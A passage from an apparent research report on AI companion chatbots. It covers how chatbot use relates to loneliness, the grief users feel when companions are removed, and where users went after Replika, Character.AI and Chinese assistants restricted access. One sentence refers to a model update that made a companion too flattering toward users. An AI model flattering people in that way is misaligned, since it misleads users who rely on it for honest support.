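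Talking to a friendly chatbot every day eased loneliness no more than writing a single sentence in a journal in a two-week trial of 296 first-semester university students, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted a randomly chosen classmate every day became less lonely. This fits with De Freitas's results if chatbots soothe people for an evening without changing how connected they feel.

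Unlike new university students, however, some people don't have others nearby. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of those who had done so had told nobody. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 91.7% of those who sought this advice called it somewhat or very helpful. People are not always good judges of advice, and a flattering answer can feel helpful. Even so, without a chatbot, a teenager who confides in no one may not talk about their feelings at all.

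Many young people use AI companions for play. Blake and colleagues analysed the discussions of 4,172 people in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform. Half were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had created their own characters. They used the characters to calm themselves, to write and improvise stories, and to try out identities. Because they had joined a fan community, they probably give a rosier picture than a random sample of users would. Berkane and colleagues found that teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts and parents in 5%, so parents who press for a ban may not know what their children would lose.

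### Who gains and who is harmed

Loneliness seems to increase both the benefit and the risk of companion use. A large study of Japanese adults found that companion users reported higher wellbeing and that the link was strongest among the loneliest, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. The paper also cites research in which wellbeing was lower among people who used companions intensively, disclosed a great deal and had little human support. Companions may help some lonely people through a bad night but lead others to stop looking for human company.

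Hours of use do not reliably distinguish harmful from harmless companion use. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active companion users, found no direct link between session length and loneliness. The two were linked indirectly through problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control. Problematic use was most common in two groups that the researchers labelled "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". As the second label implies, someone can depend on a companion and be content with it, at least for now.

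Temperament may also matter. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who most wanted social contact were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. They measured the size of these effects whether they were helpful or harmful, so the result shows who is more sensitive to companions but not whether companions help or harm them.

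The little evidence on cause and effect in teenagers suggests that distress comes before dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The review also covers a survey of 1,003 young adults, in which people at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of intensive use. Most of the other studies it covers measured people only once, so they cannot show whether chatbots make people ill or ill people seek out chatbots.

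Companion use can harm vulnerable people even if their distress came first. A chatbot could make an existing illness worse by agreeing with a paranoid belief or responding badly to talk of suicide. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, reports that dependence and loss of human contact are documented in some subgroups, but finds that nobody has measured how much of either companions cause across the population.

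### Where the preventable harm lies

An hour with an AI companion seems to do the average adult little lasting harm or good. For light users, even mild distress at losing a companion could therefore outweigh any harm a ban prevented.

Most of the harm worth preventing probably falls on a small number of people, including suicidal users, those prone to psychosis, children who encounter sexual content and adults who can't control their use. Suppose that 2% of users suffer 80% of the harm, and that a ban leads everyone else to stop with no loss or harm. If all of the 2% move to services that are twice as harmful per hour and use them for as many hours, total harm rises by 60%. If half of them move and half stop, it falls by 20%. Total harm stays the same if about 62% of them move.

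This example assumes that people who stop using companions suffer no further harm, which is doubtful for this group. If distress drew them to a companion, it will still be there after the service closes. A ban would help them most if they turned to a friend, a parent or a doctor, and least if they looked for the same conversation on a service that handles it worse.

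## What losing a companion does to users

Some people who lose an AI companion grieve as they would for a friend or a partner. This distress is the loss harm, L, in the formula for a ban's net effect. Researchers have found it in surveys, case studies and a large analysis of Reddit posts, but none of these studies followed the same people long enough to measure how much of it lasts.

### How attached users become

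De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 101 Replika users on Reddit to rate their relationships for closeness, satisfaction and support. The companion scored above a close friend on all three, and only a close family member scored higher. In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that various things in their lives had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of expected mourning, the average was 75 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for their favourite brand. They expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app, but to be about equally disappointed by losing either.

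These users were probably more attached than most, since the researchers recruited both groups from Replika communities, the second with help from the company's chief executive. Imagined grief may also differ from real grief. Still, the surveys suggest that for committed users, losing a companion is closer to losing a pet than to losing software.

### Soulmate, Replika and GPT-4o

Banks analysed 58 Soulmate users' answers to open-ended questions asked around the time of its shutdown in September 2023. Most described the loss as a death, whether metaphorical or literal. *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, in Scientific American, quotes a user named Mike, who had created a companion called Anne: "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life". Most coped by saving their companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform. Syracuse University reports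 that a few were merely disappointed. Banks worries that people whose friends and family don't recognise the loss as real may grieve deeply without support.

Replika's users lost part of a companion when Luka removed erotic role-play from the app. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023 and split them at 3 February, the date they use for the removal. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The share of negative posts then stayed above its earlier level on every day but one until the data ended nearly a month later, which was too soon to show when the mood recovered. Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022, so the change was not seasonal.

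Posts that mentioned mental health problems, using phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, but from a very small base. Mentions of refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321, so many users were also angry customers. The number of posts per day quadrupled. People write more when they are upset, so a community's posts can become gloomier even if most of its members feel no worse.

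The third case involved a general assistant. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had been talking to, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with some overlap. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai argues that taking away users' choice of model helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

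The posts came from only 381 accounts, and a protest hashtag attracts people who are already upset. But the case shows that people can grieve for a companion even when the service keeps running. This matters for laws like New York's, which cover general assistants and change how they talk to people.

### Distress across many losses

Each of these case studies covers one company and relies on people who chose to speak up. *Disrupted Companionship*, by Chau Do and colleagues, uses the same method to compare 30 events, from February 2023 to May 2026, in which a company ended or altered people's access to a companion. In eleven, a service, character or model disappeared, as with Soulmate. Twelve others limited how much users could chat or what they could chat about. The rest were changes to the underlying model, removals from an app store, and Replika's loss of erotic role-play.

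Nineteen of the events had a clear start date and enough discussion to analyse. For these, the researchers gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it. Software labelled each one according to whether it resembled writing about anxiety, stress, depression, suicide or loneliness. The researchers tracked the daily share of posts and comments with each label.

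The researchers analysed these shares with an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what followed. It can detect a sudden jump on the day of the event and a change in the slope afterwards. To allow for outside influences, such as a holiday or a distressing news story, they also used posts from three unaffected Reddit communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant.

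The estimates are changes in odds, where the odds are the share of posts with a label divided by the share without it. When a label is rare, a 10% rise in the odds is almost the same as a 10% rise in the share. If 2 in 100 posts contained suicidal language before an average event, about 2.2 in 100 would afterwards.

| Comparison | Language | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an average event, against the earlier trend | Anxious | +10.1% | 0% to 21% |
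| | Stressed | +5.8% | 0% to 12% |
| | Suicidal | +11.5% | −1% to 25% |
| Events that cut off the relationship, against those that did not | Suicidal | +45.6% | 10% to 91% |
| | Lonely | +35.2% | 3% to 77% |
| | Stressed | +12.3% | −1% to 28% |
| | Depressed | +9.7% | −1% to 20% |
| Events without practical support, against those with it | Lonely | +49.2% | 7% to 108% |
| | Depressed | +7.7% | −3% to 19% |

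The intervals for anxious and stressed language after an average event lie just above zero, and several other intervals include zero. Do and colleagues chose which results to report by how probable their direction was under the model, accepting that about 5% of them might be in the wrong direction. By that standard, they found no average rise in lonely or depressed language.

An event "cut off the relationship" if it removed or severely limited something users needed to carry it on. The withdrawal of GPT-4o counted, but an earlier update that made the same model too flattering did not. The 45.6% is the gap between the two kinds of event, so the rise in suicidal language after a severe loss is smaller. Of all 30 events, 22 cut off the relationship. If the 19 analysed events had a similar mix, the estimates imply that the odds of suicidal language rose by about 23% after events that cut off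 the relationship and fell by about 15% after the others. A full shutdown or an age bar would cut off the relationship, so the average of 11.5% probably understates the immediate effect of a ban.

Some of the distress faded within the two weeks. After an average event, the odds of stressed language fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel the initial rise after about 15 days, roughly when the data end. The gap in lonely language between events with and without support shrank by 3.8% a day, so it would close in about ten days. Do and colleagues detected no such fading in suicidal language, but it may still have faded, since two weeks is a short time to detect a trend in something rare.

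The study's largest weakness is that it measures what communities write rather than how individuals feel. As with Replika, a shock may bring distressed people to a forum without making anyone more distressed. The choice of events probably also inflates the estimates, because the study included changes short of a complete loss of access only if there was a documented negative reaction.

Do and colleagues found no extra effect when an event directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children or people using a therapy chatbot. This is weak evidence that such users cope as well as others, because only 9 of the 30 events fell into this category and a rise in distress among young users would be hard to detect on a forum where they write alongside adults.

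### Notice, support and clear endings

Many companies withdraw companions with little care. Of the 30 events, 20 came without adequate notice and 22 without any practical support, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version, a refund or a chance to say goodbye. Soulmate gave a week's notice but no practical support, and Replika gave neither.

The link between support and loneliness in the table may not be causal. Only eight events offered support, and companies that provide it may also handle the rest of the change better. Lack of notice had no detectable effect on the initial jump in distress. Depressed language then rose about 1.4% a day faster after events without notice, but the interval for that estimate also includes zero.

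Experiments have also tested whether advance notice and the option to restore a companion reduce users' sense of loss. In one by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Do and colleagues, people who knew in advance that an immersive AI conversation would end felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly. The difference was larger among those who were more attached. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Those who could return to the old version averaged 39 on the mourning scale, compared with 51 for those who could not and 16 or lower for people whose companion stayed the same. The option to go back therefore reduced the imagined loss but did not remove it.

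Both experiments concern brief or imaginary losses. A study of real losses suggests that hope of getting a companion back can prolong the distress. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 Reddit posts about companions that had changed or ended. Many users saw the companion as separate from the company that ran it. Those who believed the real companion still existed behind a new filter or model repeatedly tried to recover it. One user reloaded old conversations into a chatbot despite knowing this would fail, and described being "addicted" to the cycle.

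Users who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on, and those who ended it themselves seemed to find the most closure. The evidence for this pattern is mixed, because the paper's own summary lists repeated attempts to fix things as a common response even among people who had chosen to leave. Those people may also have been readier to leave, so a ban may not give the same closure to someone who wanted to stay.

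These findings are compatible if what matters is whether users can get the companion back. A working option to return removes the uncertainty, and so does a clear and permanent ending. An age bar does neither very well, because the companion is still available to adults and a teenager knows a false birth date might bring it back.

### Character.AI's age bar

Character.AI prepared its users more than most companies do. It limited under-18s to two hours a day in the weeks before barring them from its chatbots, announced the change in its app and user forums, and gave teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. Some of the heaviest users could keep talking to their existing characters for an hour a day for several more weeks, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*.

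Some experts thought this was still too abrupt. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned that children might be at risk of self-harm or suicide in the weeks after it took effect. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she said parents did not realise that children might feel as if their best friend had just died. She asked the California Department of Public Health to issue a public warning, but the department did not respond to KQED's questions about whether it would. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that studies children's use of technology, wanted a slower withdrawal and more help connecting distressed teenagers with clinicians.

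KQED describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had fallen in love with a chatbot. His mother took away his phone as a punishment, and he became despondent. After he died by suicide, she interpreted his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. This is one parent's account of one death, and the boy lost his phone as well as the chatbot. But it shows why the harm of using a companion can be hard to separate from the harm of losing it.

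Teenagers disagreed about Character.AI's ban on users under 18. Olga Lopez, who was 13, mourned the memories she was losing, and another teenager wrote about crying for days, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Others used the characters for comfort when they couldn't talk to friends or a therapist. But Futurism's *Big Changes* reported that several Reddit users who said they were minors welcomed the ban. One called the app a drug and added, "I want to quit, tried to, but I couldn't."

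We don't know how common either reaction was, because teenagers who felt strongly were the most likely to post. None of these reports followed them afterwards. The policy may no longer be current, since Character.AI went bankrupt in 2026, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

### A cost of bans or a sign of dependence

Critics of bans can argue that this distress is a harm the ban causes. Supporters can reply that if losing an app makes a child suicidal, the child was dangerously dependent on it, and keeping the app available would deepen the attachment. Some researchers treat the risk of loss as a defect of the product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to being discontinued as a trait through which companions can harm people.

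Grief alone doesn't show whether a companion was harmful, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their companion, and that isn't evidence that pets are harmful. To find out whether the grief reflects dependence or the loss of something useful, researchers would need to follow people for months after the loss and compare them with similar people who kept their companions. If those who lost a companion ended up sleeping better and seeing more of their friends, that would support the dependence explanation, but if they ended up lonelier, they had probably lost something useful.

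Both readings can also be true of the same person. Someone who quits smoking suffers real withdrawal but is still better off. In the formula, the distress counts towards L whatever its source, and dependence counts on the other side, as part of the harm avoided when someone stops using companions. A dependent user who moves to another companion suffers the loss and stays dependent, so the supporters' argument holds only for people who stop.

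A better argument for bans is that many users would lose their companions anyway. Of the 30 events that Do and colleagues collected, only half had a safety, legal or other compliance reason. The rest followed from business decisions or technical changes, including the collapse of funding for Moxie, a companion robot for children. If a service would have closed or changed within a few years, a ban brings the loss forward, so L should include only the extra distress of losing the companion sooner. Delay can also increase the total loss, because more people will have formed attachments by the time the companion disappears.

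### Short-term distress and lasting gains

A small, lasting fall in distress can offset a brief rise. If a ban raised the odds of suicidal language by 23% for two weeks, the rough estimate for events that cut off the relationship being 23%, a fall of about 1% over the rest of the year would offset the rise. If the rise lasted three months, the fall would have to be about 7.5%.

These figures assume that every user benefits. If only 40% of users stop and the others see no improvement, the fall among those who stop would have to be about 2% in the first case and 19% in the second. Yuan and colleagues estimated that suicidal language rose 28% to 52% more among Replika users than among similar people. This suggests that gains of the size needed are possible if companion use caused the rise and stopping would reverse it. Neither is certain, and the trials in adults found almost no average harm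 from a month of use.

Total distress over a year is also a poor measure of suicide risk, because later improvements can't make up for a death in the first fortnight. Someone who is already suicidal may be at most risk just after the companion disappears, even if they would be safer without it a year later. For these users, having somebody look out for them in the first few weeks matters more than the total over a year.

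## Where users went after companion services were restricted

Many people who lose an AI companion look for another one. Teenagers who lost access to Character.AI asked on Reddit for alternatives, small developers competed to recruit them, and Chinese users tried to transfer their companions to new services. No one yet knows how many people switched services or how many hours of use moved with them. Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to post or talk to a reporter, and traffic figures for companion sites don't separate users who lost access from everyone else.

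### Visits to Character.AI and its rivals

Visits to Character.AI's website did not fall after 25 November 2025, its deadline for barring under-18s from open-ended chat. DemandSage (2026), a site that compiles figures from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, gives 185.5 million visits for October, 181.2 million for November and 194.4 million for January. The site had about 6 million visits a day in both October and November, and November's total was lower only because the month is a day shorter. For February, Synaptic's *Top Tier* (2026) gives a Similarweb estimate of 195 million, or about 7 million a day.

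The table compares Character.AI with four services that its users might have moved to. The autumn figures for PolyBuzz, Claude and ChatGPT come from Similarweb (2025), and all the February figures come from Synaptic. The last column adjusts for February being a shorter month.

| Service | Visits in autumn 2025 | Visits in February 2026 | Change in visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 185.5 million (October) | 195 million | +16% |
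| PolyBuzz | 33.6 million (November) | 49 million | +56% |
| Claude | 180.3 million (November) | 203 million | +21% |
| ChatGPT | 5.8 billion (November) | 5.72 billion | +6% |
| JanitorAI | – | 97 million | – |

PolyBuzz grew fastest, gaining 15.4 million monthly visits, and some of its new visitors may have been teenagers from Character.AI. Jones reports that Character.AI's American visitors came 26 times a month on average. At that rate, PolyBuzz's gain would amount to about 590,000 people. But PolyBuzz may have been growing before Character.AI barred teenagers. November is also a poor baseline because Character.AI was already phasing teenagers out that month.

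In February, JanitorAI, a role-play site, had half as many visits as Character.AI. On Apple's App Store, Chai had 2.3 million monthly users that month and Character.AI had 5.3 million. JanitorAI and Chai were both large enough that they could have taken in many displaced users, but Synaptic gives only their February figures, so we don't know whether they grew.

Movement to general assistants would not show up in these totals. If under-18s made a tenth of Character.AI's visits in October and all of those visits went to ChatGPT, ChatGPT would gain 18.5 million visits a month, or 0.3% of its traffic. In a TechCrunch interview republished by BusinessGhana, Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, accepted that some teenagers might go to other AI platforms such as OpenAI's.

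### Why total visits cannot show what teenagers did

Similarweb does not publish a figure for under-18s, as Jones notes. The age shares that DemandSage reproduces start at 18 and add up to 100%, so visitors under 18 are either left out or counted as adults.

Growth in adult use could have hidden the departure of every declared minor from Character.AI. The service had more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to a court notice from state attorneys general that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users had declared themselves under 18 on 2.1 million US accounts. If both figures count the same set of accounts, declared minors held about one in ten. If they also made a tenth of all visits and all of them left, adult visits would have had to grow by 16% between October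 and January to produce the total that Similarweb estimated. That is fast growth for three months but not impossible.

The loss may also have been smaller than a tenth, because many teenagers had already left. Anand told TechCrunch that earlier safety measures, including filtered characters and limits on romantic conversations, had driven away much of the company's under-18 user base. After the ban, the teenagers who stayed could still use the site's other features and reread old chats, according to an interview that TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reposted. Similarweb counts these visits the same as a three-hour role-play session.

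The figures would not count a teenager who passed as an adult as a lost user. Blake and colleagues describe Character.AI's earlier enforcement as weak enough that signing up with a false age was easy, so the 2.1 million accounts leave out every child who entered an adult's birth date. To enforce the bar, the company introduced a model that estimates a user's age partly from the kinds of characters they chat with, and applied it to both existing and new accounts. Adults whom the model mistook for minors could prove their age to an outside firm, Persona. Doubts about the process surfaced within a day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Traffic data cannot show how many minors the model missed, which would give a rough value for c, the share of use that continues through circumvention.

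The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) stated in a complaint against the company that over 180 million people visit the website each month, but that is the number of visits. At 26 visits per person, 185 million visits would come from about 7 million people.

User counts suggest a decline, while visit counts suggest growth, and both are hard to interpret. Character.AI had long claimed about 20 million monthly users. In October 2026 its new chief executive, Colin Adams, gave a figure of about 12 million in a sworn bankruptcy declaration (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). Adams did not state whether the figure dates from before or after the bar. If the two numbers are comparable, the company lost about 8 million users, far more than its declared minors could account for. Web visits were still rising in February, three months after the bar, so much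 of that loss probably came later or on the mobile app.

Adults also had reasons to leave Character.AI. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a revolt over advertisements, usage limits, new content filters, intrusive age checks and the replacement of models that users liked. The outlet found five Reddit communities devoted to resisting the changes or finding alternatives. Attributing the fall in users to the age bar would require separating its effect from the effects of these changes.

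### Teenagers on other services

Reddit posts show that teenagers use Character.AI's competitors. Of the 3,930 posts by apparent teenagers that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, 2,254 came from Character.AI's main community and 329 from JanitorAI's. Another 39 came from a community called CharacterAIrunaways, and smaller numbers came from the communities of three other companion services, Nomi, Kindroid and Crushon. The posts do not show when these teenagers joined the other services or whether they had left Character.AI. Some may have used both at once or preferred a competitor from the start.

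Parents may be seeing some movement between platforms that teenagers do not mention. In the posts that Berkane and colleagues compared, PolyBuzz was the only companion platform that parents named more often than teenagers did. It appeared in 11% of the parents' posts that named any platform, but that is only about seven posts, which is too few to rely on but enough to justify looking further.

Users move between services often enough that *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about Character.AI, has a category for posts on why people join the service or leave it for another. The category includes the names of alternatives and the tools users have made to help each other move.

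### Developers who recruited Character.AI's users

The most direct evidence that users moved to other services comes from people who made money from it. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, June 2026) draws on a review of dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviews with four developers. After Character.AI announced its ban, many teenagers pleaded for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers went there to find customers.

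Dennis Colley, based in Canada, launched a service called HereHaven in January 2026. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," he told the Bureau. He said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". In Paris, Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and launched it in March with no existing audience. He advertises on Discord servers and keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages to advertise on. When the Bureau spoke to him, he had nearly 400 users and took in about $100 a month.

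The largest of these services was OpenCharacter, created by Minh Luong in London. Luong said that users arrived from Character.AI's communities "almost immediately". He gained the first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers. He had sold the service by the time of the interview, when he claimed it had 100,000 users. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app called AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, gave no user number. He expected stronger age checks to drive users away.

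Three of the four developers told the Bureau that they read at least some of their users' conversations. Fancsiki and his wife review whatever their system flags. Luong had read many chat logs and found them disturbing. Campo could open any conversation on his laptop, although his site told users that their chats were encrypted and private. A teenager who moves to a site like this may not know that the developer can read their chats.

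These accounts are good evidence that Character.AI's users moved to other services, and that running such a service takes little money or staff. They are poor evidence of how many users moved, because the developers supplied the numbers themselves, and developers who want to sell a service have a reason to report large ones. Luong also gave no dates for OpenCharacter's growth, so many of its users may have left Character.AI before the age bar and for other reasons.

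Even at face value, OpenCharacter's total usage was only about 0.2% of Character.AI's, assuming all users of both were active every day. Luong said the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on OpenCharacter, which comes to 50,000 hours a day for 100,000 users. Adams's declaration gives an average of two hours a day for Character.AI's 12 million users, or 24 million hours. If a large share of Character.AI's teenagers moved anywhere, most of their hours must have gone to larger services. This would also fit Hesseling's finding about crime, since displaced users should take the option that needs the least effort.

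Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika who co-wrote its report on harmful chatbots, doubts that closing small sites one by one would achieve much. "You can't legislate demand out of people's habits," she told the Bureau. She said some users are forming communities that teach each other to build chatbots outside any law or safeguard. The developers' accounts fit her view, but developers only see the users who come to their sites. A teenager who lost Character.AI and did something else with the time would not appear in their figures. López G's argument gives good reason to think that m, the share of hours that move, is above zero, but we can't use it to determine whether m is a tenth or nine tenths.

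### Replika's users in 2023

The evidence of where users went after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 is mostly indirect. Namvarpour and colleagues searched Reddit communities including ReplikaRefuge and Replika_uncensored, as well as three devoted to Soulmate and one to Paradot, both rivals of Replika. The names suggest that unhappy Replika users gathered in new places and discussed other companions, but they do not show how many people joined or when.

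Luka let existing customers switch back to the earlier version after about seven weeks, which gave some people who had left a reason to return. Users who had settled on Soulmate instead lost a second companion when that app closed in September. They would count as displaced in March and as harmed by a second loss in the autumn, but a study that followed only Replika's users for a few months would miss the second loss.

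### China's assistants and the companion apps that stayed open

Unlike Character.AI's bar, the Chinese closures removed user-made characters from AI assistants but left dedicated companion apps open. Tencent retired the characters in Yuanbao on 30 June 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba did the same in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, the day the Interim Measures took effect. The dedicated apps, including Xingye, Zhumengdao and ByteDance's Maoxiang, stayed open with new limits on minors.

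Users who lost a character in a general assistant could legally move to another app, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a three-month grace period in which users could move their characters there before ByteDance permanently deleted the characters on 15 October. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that the notice referred people to Maoxiang to create new characters and did not guarantee a transfer of existing ones or their histories. The two apps' servers are not connected, so users had to copy what they could themselves.

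In China, many users could move to an app that had to follow the same rules, whereas critics of bans usually worry that users will move to operators beyond the regulator's reach. Some users suspected that ByteDance had withdrawn a free feature to push people towards a product that earns money. Others blamed the regulation, and Yuan, Wang and colleagues do not treat either explanation as established. The number of people affected is also unclear. Doubao had over 8 million user-made characters in May 2024, when it had 26 million monthly users. By June 2026 it had 382 million users, but ByteDance had not published a newer count of characters.

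Yuan, Wang and colleagues studied how people responded by collecting posts from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, from 10 April to 10 August 2026. Their searches, which combined terms about the closures and about AI companionship, returned 4,035 usable posts. An open-weight model then picked out the relevant posts, agreeing with human judges on 94.5% of a test sample. The researchers drew 120 of the remaining 1,556 posts at random, within limits set to cover the weeks before, during and after the closures and posts of different lengths and popularity. By the time they collected the comments, 31 of these posts had disappeared, leaving 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

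Users responded in four main ways, and many tried more than one.

- **Keeping the original.** Some people left their accounts and characters in place and waited for ByteDance to reverse the decision. They often treated any copy elsewhere as temporary.
- **Moving.** Others took the character's description, conversation history, pictures and voice recordings to another service. This could take real work, including reformatting records, rewriting instructions and asking the companion to summarise its own personality before it went.
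- **Rebuilding.** A more technical group assembled a new version from separate parts, for example by paying a company for access to its model and connecting it to their own interface. Some tried to run everything at home.
- **Giving up.** Some deleted the app or cancelled their subscriptions. One person wrote about saying goodbye and relying on themselves from then on, while others started again with a new character.

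The study does not estimate how common each response was, and its sample could not support an estimate, because people who quietly stopped had little reason to post. Posts from after the closures were also more likely to be missing: 14 of the 34 sampled had vanished, compared with 10 of the 56 from before. The data end two months before the October deletion date, and at that point many users could still read their old conversations and hope for a reversal. Some of those who were waiting may have moved elsewhere or stopped after the deletion.

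### When the moved companion seems like a stranger

People who managed to move a companion often felt that it was no longer the same one. In the RedNote discussions, one user complained that the companion had forgotten their shared past and begun to mention events that never happened. Another still received loving words but felt no warmth in them. A third compared the companion's changed manner to losing a lover for the second time.

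A few users fared better. One could talk as naturally as before and found that details from earlier conversations were still available. Another rebuilt the character, the model and the shared memories in a new setting and felt that the companion had come back. Yuan, Wang and colleagues found no fixed set of features that determined whether users felt this way. People weighed memory, tone and manner together, and some stayed unsure.

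The users Sixth Tone interviewed tried other platforms but were dissatisfied with them. A postgraduate student in Kunming, who had talked to her companion for over five hours a day, built similar characters on several platforms and found each one disappointing. A woman surnamed Chen, who had modelled a character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it, moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid for another version elsewhere. It never felt the same, and she would gladly have paid to get the original back. Tang, who used Doubao to develop stories with her own characters, gave up on Maoxiang because it had advertisements and its chatbot kept slipping out of character.

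These cases are hard to sort into users who move and users who stop. Tang moved briefly and then stopped. Chen tried two new services while still wanting the old one. A survey in the first week would have counted both women as displaced, and a survey six months later might count neither.

### What makes moving easy and settling hard

Users can leave a companion service far more easily than a social network. Someone who quits Instagram loses contact with friends who stay, so people tend to remain where their friends are. A companion conversation involves one person and one model, so a user can install a rival app and be talking to a new character within minutes, without anyone else having to move.

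New services are also quick to start, as Campo's three weeks of work suggest. The communities where users trade advice are mostly on Reddit, Discord and RedNote, so closing a companion service does not break them up. On RedNote, strangers shared export tools and tutorials and set up support groups. One volunteer sorted another user's entire conversation history so that it could be kept after the closure.

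The companion itself is much harder to move to a new service. The personality a user experiences comes from a written description of the character, a record of past conversations and the model that generates the replies. Users can usually copy the description and sometimes save the record, but the operator keeps the model. A different model will respond differently to the same description. Saved conversations help only if the new service retrieves the right part when it is needed, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Some services stored imported histories without using them. The new version may also lack the companion's voice or its habit of messaging first.

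Loyalty can also keep people from switching services. Some RedNote users called those who moved to Maoxiang traitors, and others apologised for having done so. Several worried that the new service would also remove their companion. Because operators control all these services, users who switch still depend on a company, though a different one.

People on Character.AI often chat with many characters, so they may lose little by moving, though many had also made their own characters. Users who have had a single companion for several years lose the most. In the RedNote discussions, some of these users gave up and others kept searching.

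### A study that would measure the share

To find out where users go after a restriction, researchers would need a panel like the one Brown and colleagues used for adult websites, running from before the restriction to long after it. The panel would need to include teenagers, with their parents' consent, and recruit from the general population instead of companion forums. Software on each participant's phone and computer would log the minutes spent on every companion service and general assistant, without recording what anyone wrote. Participants would also need to report how much of their time on general assistants went to companionship and how much to homework. Questionnaires would cover what the software cannot detect, such as a false birth date, a sibling's account or a model running at home.

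The study would also need a comparison group of people who did not lose access. After an age restriction, 16- and 17-year-olds could be the affected group and 18- and 19-year-olds the comparison group. If the older group's hours on PolyBuzz rose as much as the younger group's, the restriction probably did not cause the increase. After a full shutdown, users of a rival service could be the comparison group.

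One survey would not be enough, because the break-even r, the relative harm above which the ban backfires, can change over time. Suppose c is 0.1, nobody suffers loss harm and whatever else replaces the companion is harmless. If 60% of the old hours are on other services after a week, the break-even r is 1.5. If only 30% are still there after six months because people like Tang have given up, it is 3. Researchers would want weekly readings for the first month and then monthly readings for a year.

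The sample would have to be large enough to examine heavy users separately. Estimating a share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 people. If one in ten users is a heavy user, the study would need about 3,850 users, plus more to allow for dropouts.

An easier first step would use existing data. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examines how people talk about romance with AI, using 1.38 million posts about AI companions by 391,191 Reddit users in 60 communities from March 2017 to August 2025. Researchers could track usernames across these communities around February 2023 to see how many of Replika's active posters appeared in its rivals' forums. This would measure posting rather than use, and the data end three months before Character.AI's restriction.

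The possible closure of Character.AI may give researchers a much larger opportunity to study where users go. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and stated in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if no bidder offered to keep it running. Any sale has to close by 17 December, according to Rijo's report on the company's losses. A shutdown would take the service away from about 12 million people of all ages at once, and none of them could get round it by giving a false age. Researchers who want a reliable baseline have to recruit users before the closure, because afterwards participants would have to recall how many hours they used to spend there.

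## How safe the alternatives are

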